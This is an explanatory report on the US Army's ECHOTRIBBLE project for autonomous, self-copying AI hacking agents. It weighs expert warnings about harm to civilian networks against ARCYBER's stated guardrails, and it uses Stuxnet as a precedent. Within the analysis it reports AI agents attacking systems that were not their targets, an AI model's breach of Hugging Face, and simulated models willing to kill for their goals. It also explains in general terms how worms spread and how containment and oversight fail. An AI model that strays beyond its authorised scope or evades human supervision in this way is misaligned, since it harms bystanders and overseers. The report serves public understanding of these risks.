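# Could the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents spread to civilian networks? The expert warnings and the evidence

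## What ECHOTRIBBLE is, and how software that copies itself works

ECHOTRIBBLE is a US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) project to develop AI agents that move through a network on their own, copy themselves to other devices, find a target and disable it. ARCYBER runs the Army's defensive and offensive operations in computer networks. So far, soldiers, including those of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, have done most of the Army's hacking themselves. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published by the American news site The Intercept on 19 October 2026, reported that ARCYBER wants to hand some attacks to AI. The article also included experts' warnings about damage to systems the Army never meant to hit.

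Nobody has shown publicly that the Army has used an ECHOTRIBBLE agent or that a working one exists. Any statement about how the agents would behave is therefore an inference from the project's documents and from similar software.

### Agents, worms and payloads

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. The model is often a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. If a user asks an agent to book a trip, it searches for flights, compares prices, fills in a form and tries another site if the form fails. Nobody wrote those steps down beforehand. An agent can break into computers in the same way. The program collects what information it can about a network, the model picks an action, and the program runs it. The model then uses the result to choose the next action.

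Attackers already work this way. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US civilian cyber defence agency, reports many such intrusions at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the bulletin, the tools exploit the same weaknesses with the same techniques as before, but they let attackers work faster, attack more organisations and try a wider variety of routes.

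A worm is software that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another without a person's help. A copy on one machine looks for other machines it can reach, usually by sending short messages to network addresses and noting which ones answer. It enters one of them through a flaw in that machine's software, or with a password or access key from the machine it already occupies. It then transfers a copy of itself and starts it. The new copy begins its own search, which can find different machines because it starts from a different place. An office laptop may reach file servers that can't be accessed from the internet, and a contractor's computer may reach the networks of several clients.

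The payload is the part of an attack program that does the damage, as distinct from the part that spreads it. It can act on every machine the worm enters, or only on those that match a description. Even on machines where the payload never acts, the worm uses memory and network capacity, may cause a crash, and leaves the owner with an infection to find and remove.

Operators steer such software through command and control, the connection they use to send orders to a program and receive its reports. They can use it to change the target or order the program to stop. Without a working connection, the program has only the instructions it already contains.

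A conventional worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods and fixed rules for using them, so an analyst who has the code can usually work out what it would do on a given machine. An agent's behavior is much harder to predict because the model generates each action from what the program has just found. Antipov (2026), in *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов*, an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, identifies this choice of actions as ECHOTRIBBLE's main risk. If the agent misidentifies a device, takes a badly chosen route or has too broad a trigger, it could affect systems the operator did not intend to attack.

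### How a civilian system can come to harm

Containment means keeping an attack program on the systems its operator meant it to reach. Spillover is a broader term for harm to any system that was not the target. It can happen in three ways.

The program may copy itself to a civilian system, where the copy runs and perhaps sets off its payload. It may pass through a civilian system, such as a company's server, on its way elsewhere, and change settings, open access or provoke a counterattack. Or it may disable something the civilian system depends on, such as a hosting company, a power supply or a communications link, without entering the system itself.

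Containment works well against unwanted spread, but it doesn't protect a hospital that shares an internet provider with the target. If an operator orders a program to knock out that provider, the hospital can lose its connection even though the program never spreads beyond the systems it was meant to reach. Protecting the hospital depends on the choice of target and on knowing who else relies on it. Conversely, a worm may spread to thousands of computers and harm almost none of them.

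### The documents

ARCYBER runs the project through two bodies. One is its technology centre, ArCTIC, whose job is to create and incorporate software that speeds up the Army's use of new applications, according to Wills (2026) in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*. The other is the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a nonprofit that connects companies with the command. *Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC)*, a profile by the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center, dates its founding to December 2020. CFIC works with ARCYBER under an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a form of contract that lets the Pentagon develop prototypes outside most of its ordinary purchasing rules.

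Much of what is known about ECHOTRIBBLE comes from public documents. CFIC has posted event pages, a written summary of a meeting with companies and the slides from that meeting. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report for the technology site TNW, describes them. The Intercept also obtained a question-and-answer document for vendors, which other outlets know only through Biddle's article. One of these outlets, the AI incident site Bot Mutiny, summarizes that article in detail in *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

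| What the Army asks for | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Moving through infrastructure alone; "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" | CFIC's event summary (public) |
| "Minimal human oversight"; operation in contested, air-gapped or cloud-native systems | CFIC's event page (public) |
| Stealth, low use of computing resources, noticing changes and anomalies | CFIC's project requirements (public) |
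| Copies tailored to other devices on the network | Slides of 24 June 2026 (public) |
| Offensive missions as the main focus; the meaning of "neutralizing" | Vendor question-and-answer document (The Intercept only) |
| "Self-Directed Behavior"; "predefined triggers"; few reports home; deletion after the task | The Intercept's reporting; Bot Mutiny's digest does not link these to a particular document |

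Biddle reports that the Army describes the project in the vendor document as "primarily focused" on offensive missions, although the public wording alone could describe a defensive tool that finds intruders inside the Army's own networks and removes them. Neutralising could mean disabling the threat, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the system it is on. A temporary shutdown and a permanent deletion would have very different effects on anyone who depends on the machine.

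### What the requirements would mean in practice

With minimal oversight and self-directed behaviour, the agent would act without a soldier approving each step. The operator would influence it mostly beforehand, through the predefined triggers, which Bot Mutiny describes as initial settings that dictate what and where to attack. Antipov says they would also set when the agent starts to act. Between release and trigger, the agent would navigate on its own.

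To stay hidden, the agents would send few reports home, since a defender might notice any message leaving the network, and they would disguise the ones they had to send. The operator would therefore learn little about where the copies are and, as a later section explains, would find it harder to call them back. After finishing the task, the agents would delete themselves, ideally before the target's owner noticed anything. Deletion would also remove evidence that the owner of a civilian system might need to learn what had happened.

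It remains unclear where the AI model would run. Capable models need powerful processors and many gigabytes of memory, so an agent could leave its model on a distant server and consult it over the internet. Each copy would then be small, but it would create regular outside traffic and could not consult the model without a connection. A small model inside every copy would work offline, but it would take up noticeable space on each device and would probably make worse decisions. A third design would put the model on one strong machine inside the target network to serve the copies around it. The choice matters for spillover because a copy can keep planning after it loses its connection only if it carries its own model.

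An air-gapped system is a computer or network with no connection to outside networks, an arrangement common in military and industrial settings. Antipov points out that the public documentation requires only that the agent be able to work inside such a system once someone or something has delivered it there. Biddle's article, which describes software that hops between devices and hits air-gapped targets too, could be read to mean that the agent would cross the gap by itself. It could be delivered on a USB stick, a technician's laptop or equipment that an attacker tampered with before installation, and the same carriers can take a copy out again. While an agent is inside, its operator has no ordinary way to reach it, so its behavior would depend entirely on the triggers and the model's own choices.

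The requirement to work in cloud-native systems raises a different problem, because cloud companies run many customers' software on shared machines and services. An agent might disable one customer's software without affecting the others, but disabling a shared service could cut off customers with no link to the target.

### The laptop example

An example in the slides from June is the most concrete public description of how ECHOTRIBBLE would spread. Someone uploads the software to a laptop. The software then "identifies other potential targets" on the same network, according to Bot Mutiny's quotation from the slides. It finds an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC, and makes a copy of itself adapted to each.

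Finding the other devices is the easy part, because computers and tablets on a local network regularly announce themselves so that printers, speakers and shared folders will work. Their replies to simple queries also often reveal which operating system they run.

Tailoring the copies is harder and more important. A program built for Windows will not normally run on a Mac, and neither version will run on an iPad, where Apple also blocks software without an approved digital signature. Such incompatibilities have confined many worms to one family of machines, whether or not this was intended. ECHOTRIBBLE would remove that barrier. Homes, schools and businesses use all three devices, as do armed forces, so an agent could not reliably identify a military system from the device type alone.

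The slide's wording would fit two designs. The Army could build a version for each common platform in advance and have the agent pick the right one, or the AI model could write or adapt the code on the spot for whatever device it found. Ready-made versions would let the Army test each one in a laboratory first and know which kinds of device the software could infect. If the model produced the code on the spot, the Army couldn't list those devices in advance, and a new copy could contain an error that nobody had the chance to catch.

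The example does not cover how the iPad version would get onto the iPad, which would require a flaw to exploit or valid credentials. It also does not show whether each new copy would repeat the search. If each copy did, a device that also connected to a home or company network could carry the process there. A target check, which confirms that the program is on the intended system, could come before the copying, before the payload runs, or both. If it came only before the payload, copies could build up on machines that were never targets, even if every copy stayed harmless.

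### From the June event to a selected bid

CFIC and ArCTIC presented the project at an in-person event in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 June 2026. The summary lists 43 attendees from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and the US Air Force's 305th Cyberspace Operations Squadron. Companies later submitted 65 white papers (short written proposals). Five companies presented to an assessment team at a virtual event from 6 to 8 October, and the team picked one bid on the last day. All the companies learned their status on 13 October, according to CFIC's website as Stanciuc reports it. The website does not name the winner, but it says that a statement of work (what the company must deliver) and a contract will follow.

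This record settles a disagreement in the press. The selection was already eleven days old on 19 October, when Pearl's (2026) Gizmodo article, *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, described the tool as "still in the whitepaper phase". Pearl had better grounds for doubting that the Army had obtained a working hacking tool from the project.

A winning bid does not lead directly to a contract. CFIC ran another competition in 2026, for AI software that develops payloads. *AI Effects at the Edge Assessment Event*, the competition's listing on the government tender tracker HigherGov, shows a similar order of stages: submissions, a first round of selection, virtual demonstrations and then "potential" follow-on contracts.

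The June slides gave a delivery date of around 23 November for a prototype, about six months after the start of work. To meet that schedule, work would have had to start in late May, but companies did not meet in Augusta until a month later, and the team did not choose a bid until 8 October, 46 days before the delivery date. If the six months run from a contract signed after 8 October, the prototype would arrive in April 2027 at the earliest. The November date looks like an early plan that has probably slipped, unless the chosen company already had most of the software.

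No contract, company name or finished prototype seems to have appeared in news coverage by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because an award through an intermediary such as CFIC may attract no public notice, and the Army has reason to say little about an offensive tool.

### What the published record leaves out

No containment requirement for ECHOTRIBBLE is known to have been published. Such a requirement could define the program's scope, which is the set of systems an operator has authorised it to enter or affect. It could require the program to check each target before copying itself and again before running its payload. It could also limit the number of copies, and require an expiry date after which the program no longer spreads and a kill switch, which is a condition or signal that makes it stop running or spreading.

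The closest thing to a limit on spread in the reported requirements is the set of predefined triggers, which would govern where the agent attacks. Unless they also governed where it may copy itself, they would not stop it from spreading. Deletion after the task would remove copies that had finished their work, but a copy that reached the wrong network and never found a target would not finish its task, so it would not delete itself. The designers may well have considered this problem, and a simple time limit would solve much of it, but the reported requirements do not show that they have.

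CFIC's payload competition required bidders to obtain an Authority to Operate, the formal approval for running software on military systems, through automated security scans, according to HigherGov. This approval protects the networks where the Army runs the software, but it does not address what the software might do to other networks.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, argues that AI agents are changing cyber operations faster than people are developing ways to deploy them responsibly. It calls the result a "control deficit", with technical robustness, trust between people and AI, and governance all underdeveloped. The paper covers the whole field and is not evidence about ECHOTRIBBLE's design, but it makes it harder to assume that adequate controls already exist and simply went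 unmentioned.

The Army may nonetheless have set limits in private. ARCYBER did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage, and documents written to attract bidders rarely contain a full specification. Any containment terms would most naturally go in the statement of work, which CFIC still listed as a future step when it announced the winning bid.

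## What the experts warned in October 2026, and what the Army has said

In The Intercept's article of 19 October 2026, three people outside the Army each warned of a different danger from ECHOTRIBBLE: a professor of machine learning, the head of a security company and a researcher who studies military AI. A week earlier, ARCYBER's commander had spoken publicly about how the command controls its AI agents, but the agents he described work on the Army's own network.

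### The three experts

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that it is "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats, because current AI fails in ways researchers already know about. He said that AI systems have "knowingly" attacked systems that were not their intended targets, and that in simulations they have been willing to kill to achieve their goals.

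Krueger also founded Evitable, an organisation that advocates a moratorium on AI development. He would probably object to almost any weapon built on current AI, so readers can learn little about ECHOTRIBBLE in particular from his overall verdict. But anyone can check his claim about past attacks against the incidents. The hardest part to check is whether an agent attacked "knowingly". More information might help an agent that hits the wrong system by mistake, but not one that recognises a system as off limits and attacks it anyway. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of what the agent had found out before it acted. The simulations are less relevant to whether the agents could spread, since they concern what a model will sacrifice for a goal in an invented situation, not how software moves between networks.

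Hyrum Anderson is co-founder and chief executive of the AI security firm Abundant and previously worked in cybersecurity at Microsoft and for the US government. According to Bot Mutiny, he said of an ECHOTRIBBLE agent: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He imagined an agent going through a US water utility, because the adversary had set up its command and control there, and taking down the utility too. He also said that many organisations, including small businesses, law firms and operators of critical infrastructure, have no cybersecurity professional on staff. He worries that an attack could hit them directly or catch them in its "blast radius".

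Anderson has a commercial stake, because security firms can gain business when organisations fear attacks by AI. His experience also makes him well placed to judge how an attack spreads through other people's networks. But he put his main point as a question and did not estimate how often such damage would occur.

William Marcellino is a senior behavioral scientist at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, including the armed forces. He said that today's public AI technology lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. He sees a real chance that powerful machines with no judgement will pursue their operators' goal in a way nobody intended if they have poor scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives an AI model tools and can block some of its actions.

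Marcellino's warning is the most conditional of the three. It covers publicly available technology, and the Army may have something better. It also implies that good scaffolding, which the Army could build and test, would lower the risk.

### How a route to an enemy can run through a water utility

Anderson's example rests on the common practice of breaking into other people's machines and relaying traffic through them. Hackers who sent orders straight from a military building would be easy to trace. A small utility's server makes a good relay because it runs day and night, has an address that arouses no suspicion, and may have nobody watching it for intruders. The hackers install a program on it that passes their orders to infected machines elsewhere and collects the replies, so anyone who traces the attack arrives at the utility.

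If ARCYBER orders an agent to disable this command and control, the target may be the hijacked server, because the adversary's software runs on it. A target check would then succeed, since the agent has found what its operator described, but the utility could still lose the server. Or the target may be a computer abroad, which the agent reaches by following the adversary's connection through the utility. The harm would then come from whatever the agent changes, overloads or shuts down on the way.

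The consequences would depend on what the server does. If it handles only billing, customers might get their invoices late. If it can also reach the equipment that controls pumps and chemical dosing, a failure might force staff to run the plant by hand. The consequences would also depend on how the agent neutralised the threat. Deleting only the adversary's program would help the utility, but disabling the whole server could cause these disruptions.

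An agent inside a network would find it hard to follow a rule against touching American systems. Internal networks around the world reuse the same ranges of private addresses, so a machine's local address doesn't show which country it is in or who owns it. The agent would have to rely on other clues, such as the time zone, the names of user accounts or the public address through which the network reaches the internet. A capable AI model might interpret these clues better than a conventional worm could, which is an advantage for ECHOTRIBBLE. Even if the agent followed the rule, the rule would not protect systems in other countries, such as those of a utility in Canada or Germany.

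*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), an NPR report, describes a cyberattack in late July that state officials said targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The attackers went after operating technology, the equipment that runs the physical plant. This supports the first half of Anderson's premise, that hostile hackers can reach such utilities. It does not show that they use utilities as bases for attacking others, which is what would lead an Army agent to a utility.

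### One article behind most of the coverage

By 21 October at least seven outlets had covered ECHOTRIBBLE, but the expert warnings in that coverage trace back to Biddle's article. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, published on 20 October, credits The Intercept in its second sentence. Its headline says experts warn of "disastrous consequences", which is stronger than Biddle's summary that the potential for "serious mishaps" is immense. On the same day Abdullahi (2026), in *ECHOTRIBBLE*, an article for the security site eSecurity Planet, raised questions about human oversight, containment and risks to civilian networks. Neither article is known to include original interviews, so neither adds independent support for the warnings.

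Another reporter, Stanciuc, compared the story with CFIC's public records. The comparison independently confirms that the project exists and what the Army asked for, but it doesn't show whether the agents would cause harm. For the warning, the summary of Stanciuc's article uses Anderson's question about the path.

Pearl repeated Krueger's quotation from The Intercept but reached a calmer conclusion. According to Pearl, incidents such as an AI agent's breach of the AI company Hugging Face have caused no major damage, and rogue agents are more like complex systems that glitch than machines that want to hurt people. The lack of major damage counts against the most alarming headlines. It is weaker evidence about ECHOTRIBBLE, because nobody had told the agents in those incidents to attack anything, whereas the Army would equip its agents to disable their targets.

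Antipov added his own analysis, without quoting an expert. Besides the possible errors described in the previous section, he argued that the more independent a program is, the harder it is to list in advance everything it might cause. This reasoning is sound for agents in general, but it offers no way to estimate how likely any particular harm is.

The public warnings come from only three experts and a few reporters. The experts have different backgrounds and do not simply repeat one another, but one journalist chose all three. Bot Mutiny's digest of Biddle's article mentions no expert who defended the project.

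### Five claims to test

The warnings contain at least five separate claims, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Who made it | What evidence would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent harms systems along its route | Anderson; Antipov also mentions a badly chosen route | Attacks that damaged machines or services between the attacker and the target |
| The agent mistakes another device for its target | Antipov, a reporter | Target checks that failed, or held, on similar systems |
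| The agent or its copies leave the scope | Krueger, on agents that attack unintended systems; Abdullahi raises containment | Worms that spread past their targets; agents that broke into systems outside their task |
| The agent judges side effects badly | Marcellino | Tests of whether models notice harm to third parties and stop |
| The attack reaches civilian organisations with no security staff | Anderson | Records of who suffered in past attacks and how they recovered |

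The experts said little about copying. In remarks reported by Biddle and Bot Mutiny, Anderson talks about the agent's path, Krueger about attacks on unintended systems and Marcellino about judgement. The comparison with a worm is Biddle's, and Abdullahi raises containment. The fear that copies of an Army agent might spread through civilian networks is therefore mostly one that reporters inferred from the laptop example and the rest of the project's documents. It may still be correct, but the three experts are not reported as endorsing it.

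The claims would also need different remedies. A better target check might prevent mistaken identity, but it would not help a utility whose server hosts the adversary's software. A strict scope could keep copies out of a neighbouring company's network, but it would not protect systems the operator had authorised by mistake. A person who approves each action could make up for a model's poor judgement of side effects, provided they understand the network and have time to check.

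Organisations without security staff would face several of these dangers at once. They tend to leave known flaws unpatched, which makes their systems easy for an adversary to hijack and for an agent to enter. They would also be slow to notice an intrusion.

### What ARCYBER's commander said

The Intercept asked ARCYBER how it would keep the software from causing inadvertent damage, and the command did not respond. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, had spoken at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army in Washington on 12 October, a week before the article appeared. His remarks show how the command describes its own controls, though they came too early to be a reply to the published warnings.

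Eubank said none of ARCYBER's agents "have strayed to this point", according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). He credited a "tight framework". The command treats each agent like a human operator and sets guardrails that limit what it may do. Human operators check its work and retrain it before moving on to the next task. The guardrails draw on what people have learned from running, defending and attacking networks. Eubank also described asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

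*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes Eubank as saying at the same conference, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop." The phrase usually means that a person must review or approve what a system does. At ARCYBER, soldiers watch agents carry out routine tasks, and every team of agents checks in daily with a human team. A command governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. A daily check-in is much looser than approval of every command, and Eubank's reported remarks do not specify which actions need a person's approval beforehand.

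### Task Force Lexington

These agents belong to Task Force Lexington, which ARCYBER set up in April 2026 to build AI agents for particular jobs. Eubank revealed the task force in August at a conference in Augusta, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. It had about eight to ten members, including soldiers and civilians, and took about 45 days to create and train agents that imitate how people work. Its planned roles included developers, data engineers and analysts who examine individual computers. Some agents had already joined red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses.

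By August, ARCYBER was also using 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" to search the Defense Department's network every day. By October, Task Force Lexington had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents first practised in an isolated test environment, then gradually began work on the Army's part of the department's network.

Eubank's clean record very probably doesn't cover ECHOTRIBBLE, because he spoke only four days after the assessment team chose a bid. In DefenseScoop's October report, he describes how the task force trains its agents, tests them and lets them onto the Army's network. He doesn't discuss ECHOTRIBBLE in that report or in Ceder's.

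### How far this answers the warnings

Eubank's account addresses some of the concerns. Starting agents in a sandbox and granting them permission task by task is a sensible way to find out whether they stay within their scope. A human supervisor can also supply the judgement that Marcellino finds missing, at least if they see an action in time. Eubank mentioned lessons from attacking networks, so the command probably sees guardrails as a concern for offence as well as defence. The same governance board could plausibly oversee ECHOTRIBBLE, though nobody has said publicly that it will.

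ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would work under very different conditions, however. Task Force Lexington's agents operate on a network that the Defense Department owns and can inspect, where administrators can undo mistakes. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would operate on foreign systems with little oversight. They would also copy themselves, which Lexington's agents are not reported to do. An agent that behaves well under daily supervision may behave differently on unfamiliar machines with nobody checking.

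The clean record is short, too. If 17 elements worked every day from 19 August, when Eubank revealed them, to 12 October, they would have completed 918 days of work (17 × 54). When no failures have been recorded, a statistical rule of thumb is that the true failure rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence. Here that would be 3/918, or about one stray for every 306 days of an element's work, which is roughly one every 18 days with 17 elements running. The calculation treats each day as an independent trial and assumes that the command would notice every stray. It shows only how much risk such a record cannot rule out. Agents may also have worked on the network before August. The Army has not published the number of tasks its agents have completed or its definition of straying, so outsiders cannot make a better estimate.

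Eubank did not address Anderson's two concerns in the reported remarks. A rule that keeps an agent within its assigned job on an Army network does not determine what the agent should do when an enemy's command and control runs on a utility's server. Human supervision at ARCYBER also would not give a small business anyone to detect and repair the damage.

Another of Eubank's remarks gives more weight to Marcellino's point about knowledge of the world. Eubank said in August that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable that AI companies sell, partly because of their cost. If ECHOTRIBBLE used smaller models to save money or to fit on captured devices, its agents would probably know less about the world than the public systems Marcellino had in mind. The Army has not said which model the project would use.

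### The pressure to remove the human

Eubank told a panel that balancing the risk is a "delicate dance" because agents "move a lot faster than humans move", according to coverage by AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and cyber defence. In Ceder's report, Eubank gave the example of an agent that took two days to do work that takes an analytics support officer six months. If a person had to approve every step, much of that advantage would disappear.

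The Army talks about full autonomy for defensive agents as a possible later stage. In August remarks about Project Griffin, an effort to build such agents, its principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said they would respond to intruders together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", DefenseScoop reported. ECHOTRIBBLE, by contrast, requires minimal oversight from the outset, although its mission is more dangerous for outsiders. That requirement could still allow a commander to approve each mission, its target and its triggers before release.

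The Army knows about the failures that worry its critics. An Army official acknowledged an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, according to the same DefenseScoop report. This knowledge at least makes it more likely that ARCYBER will ask its contractor for safeguards.

### Replies since October

News coverage through early December 2026 does not seem to include a later answer from ARCYBER about ECHOTRIBBLE's safeguards. No member of Congress seems to have publicly challenged the project, and no named analyst seems to have defended it. Because offensive tools are kept secret, the Army's silence is poor evidence either way.

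The case for the project can only be inferred from officials' general remarks. According to DefenseScoop's October report, they argue that adversaries already use AI agents against the United States and that the technology is too powerful not to use. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, a deputy chief of staff of the Army, said on the panel AFCEA covered that agentic AI can help win on the battlefield. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* adds that human commanders still decide which operational risks machines may handle. These are reasons to develop agents under human control, but they do not explain how a self-copying agent with little supervision would avoid civilian systems.

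A defender of ECHOTRIBBLE could more strongly argue that the Army wants stealth. Every unnecessary copy and every crashed machine gives the enemy another chance to discover the operation, so the Army has reason to keep the agents few and quiet even if it gives no thought to civilians. But that reason would be weakest in the organisations Anderson worries about, because a copy on a network that nobody monitors is unlikely to reveal the operation.

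## Stuxnet: a targeted weapon that spread far and did little harm outside

Stuxnet was a worm designed to damage centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. It reached about 100,000 computers, even though its builders had strong reasons to keep it hidden. Sanger (2012) attributed it to the United States and Israel in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times article based on interviews with unnamed officials. Stuxnet is the closest known precedent for ECHOTRIBBLE, because its operators aimed it at an isolated site and then had to let it spread there on its own.

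Stuxnet shows why it helps to distinguish containing a weapon's spread from containing its damage. Its operators failed to keep copies off other people's computers, but they largely kept the payload from acting there.

### How it reached the centrifuges

The machinery at Natanz ran on industrial controllers, small computers that operate equipment such as valves and motors. The controllers had no internet connection, but engineers programmed them from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. Stuxnet reached the centrifuges through those computers.

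The *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by the American security company Symantec, traced the first infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The Russian security company Kaspersky identified them, with varying certainty, in *Stuxnet* (2014). Four supplied industrial automation, and the fifth was probably the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. Employees of such companies could unknowingly carry an infected laptop or USB stick past the plant's guards.

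Stuxnet spread on USB sticks by exploiting a Windows flaw that let it run as soon as someone viewed the stick's contents. It spread across local networks through shared folders and flaws in Windows services, including the print service. It also hid in project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. On computers with Step 7, it replaced the component that passes code to the controller, which let it insert its own code and hide that code from engineers.

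*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study by a German specialist in control-system security, describes two Stuxnet payloads. The earlier one closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges and strained their rotors. Meanwhile, it replayed 21 seconds of normal readings in a loop so that operators saw nothing wrong. The later payload sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. After about a month, it slowed them almost to a stop and then brought them back up, through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

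Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out gradually, because wrecking hundreds at once would have revealed the sabotage. According to Sanger, the last of a series of attacks in 2010 temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated that the attacks delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted the delay was that long.

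The first known version of Stuxnet spread far less readily. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, reports that this version moved only through infected Step 7 project files. Later versions added the network and USB methods. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their direct access to the people who worked on the controllers, or that other contractors looked after the system that set the rotor speeds. If so, they accepted wider spread because they no longer knew a direct route to the target. An ECHOTRIBBLE operator who can't deliver an agent straight to its target would be tempted to do the same.

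### The target check

Before the later payload changed any speeds, Stuxnet tested whether it had found the right plant. According to Symantec, it required all of the following:

- a particular model of Siemens controller, with a particular communications module;
- at least 33 frequency converters, which control the speed of motors, from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish;
- about 13 days of readings that showed the motors running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second).

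Waterworks, ventilation systems and gas pipelines also use frequency converters, but few civilian plants would run dozens of these particular converters at such high frequencies (mains power is only 50 or 60 hertz). The check was meant to keep the payload from sabotaging the wrong plant, and it seems to have worked. No plant outside Iran is publicly known to have suffered physical damage from Stuxnet. But a factory might not have recognised or reported such damage, so the strictness of the check is better evidence that Stuxnet did little harm elsewhere than the absence of reports is.

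The check did not limit copying. Before installing itself on a computer, Stuxnet examined details such as the Windows version, but not whether the computer had any connection to Natanz.

Symantec also found a small gap in Stuxnet's targeting. The later versions still contained an unfinished form of the valve attack, which had a looser check than the payload the attackers meant to use. When an engineer updated any controller of a second Siemens model, Stuxnet copied parts of this code to it. A missing function kept the code from running. But if the controller already held a block of data with a certain number, Stuxnet could change three bytes of that block and disrupt whatever the controller was running. Symantec describes this as a possibility and reports no case of it.

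### The cap on USB sticks

Stuxnet deleted its files from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers. By default, an infected computer also stopped infecting new sticks 21 days after it was infected. The designers have not explained these limits, but such limits would keep a stick from infecting every computer it was plugged into and would leave fewer copies for someone to notice.

The cap applied to each stick separately, so it did not limit the total number of infections. Suppose one stick infects three computers, each of them infects one new stick, and each new stick infects three more computers. After ten rounds, 88,572 computers carry the worm, although no stick has infected more than three. The cap also did not limit spread over local networks, where Stuxnet could copy itself without a stick.

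Nobody knows how many infections the cap prevented. When Symantec mapped the infections it could trace, most computers appeared to have passed the worm to only one other. A cap might produce that pattern, but Symantec thought it was due more to the small number of samples recovered.

### The expiry date

Stuxnet had an expiry date in its settings, 24 June 2012, after which it would not install itself or copy itself to a USB stick. The date was presumably meant to keep the worm from circulating for years on computers that nobody updated, as old worms often do. It came too late to limit the main outbreak, since the Belarusian company VirusBlokAda had reported the worm on 17 June 2010.

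The attackers could also change the cutoff date. According to Symantec, the version compiled in April 2010 could spread by USB until a later date than the March version could. The check relied on each computer's clock, so a machine set to the wrong year could still have been infected after the cutoff.

The date would not have cleaned an infected controller either. Once the code is in place, a controller works without the Windows computer that programmed it, and Langner found nothing in Stuxnet that could disable the payload there. He argues that the attackers had no technical means of calling off the sabotage, although Sanger's sources implied that President Obama had that choice when they described him asking in the summer of 2010, "Should we shut this thing down?"

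In principle, the attackers may have been able to remove Stuxnet from some infected computers that had an internet connection. Stuxnet contained a routine for removing itself from Windows, and its command and control servers could send new code to those computers. The attackers lost any chance of doing this in Iran in August 2010, when the national telecommunications provider blocked connections to the servers.

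### How far it went

Symantec began monitoring traffic to those servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran, which leaves roughly 40,000 elsewhere.

The true total was probably higher. Symantec could see only computers that contacted the servers, so it missed isolated ones. From 22 August, Iran's block also hid new infections in that country, so the Iranian share may be too low. Kaspersky wrote of hundreds of thousands of infected computers but did not explain how it reached that figure.

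Stuxnet also infected the American oil company Chevron. Rozenshtein (2012) reports in *Stuxnet Infected Chevron*, on the legal site Lawfare, that Chevron found the worm after Stuxnet became public knowledge in July 2010 and apparently suffered no damage. Chevron disclosed the infection only in November 2012, and other companies may never have disclosed theirs. Seed Daily's *Chevron says hit by Stuxnet virus in 2010* (2012) quotes Mark Koelmel, a manager at Chevron, who doubted that the US government "even realized how far (the virus) had spread".

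### How it got out

Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the computers it had passed through, which let investigators reconstruct its path. Symantec used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at the five organisations. The Langner Group called this account plausible in *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011), but had no access to the data. Kaspersky later examined more than 2,000 samples of its own and identified the same five organisations by name.

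The widest branch of the Stuxnet infection began on 23 March 2010 at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. A month later the worm passed from there to another network, which Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh had many computers and dealt with dozens of other businesses. By July this branch had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

Kaspersky's logs contain no sign that two other infections, at the automation companies Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed in July 2009, spread beyond those companies. The attackers had used an older version there, with fewer ways to spread, so the comparison is imperfect. The April 2010 version is a better test because it was almost identical to the March version. It also infected Behpajooh, in May, but hardly spread. It had less time to spread before the worm was discovered, and Symantec cautions that the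 recovered samples may give a skewed picture. Even so, the results suggest that a worm's reach depends heavily on which computer it starts from and whom that computer's owner does business with.

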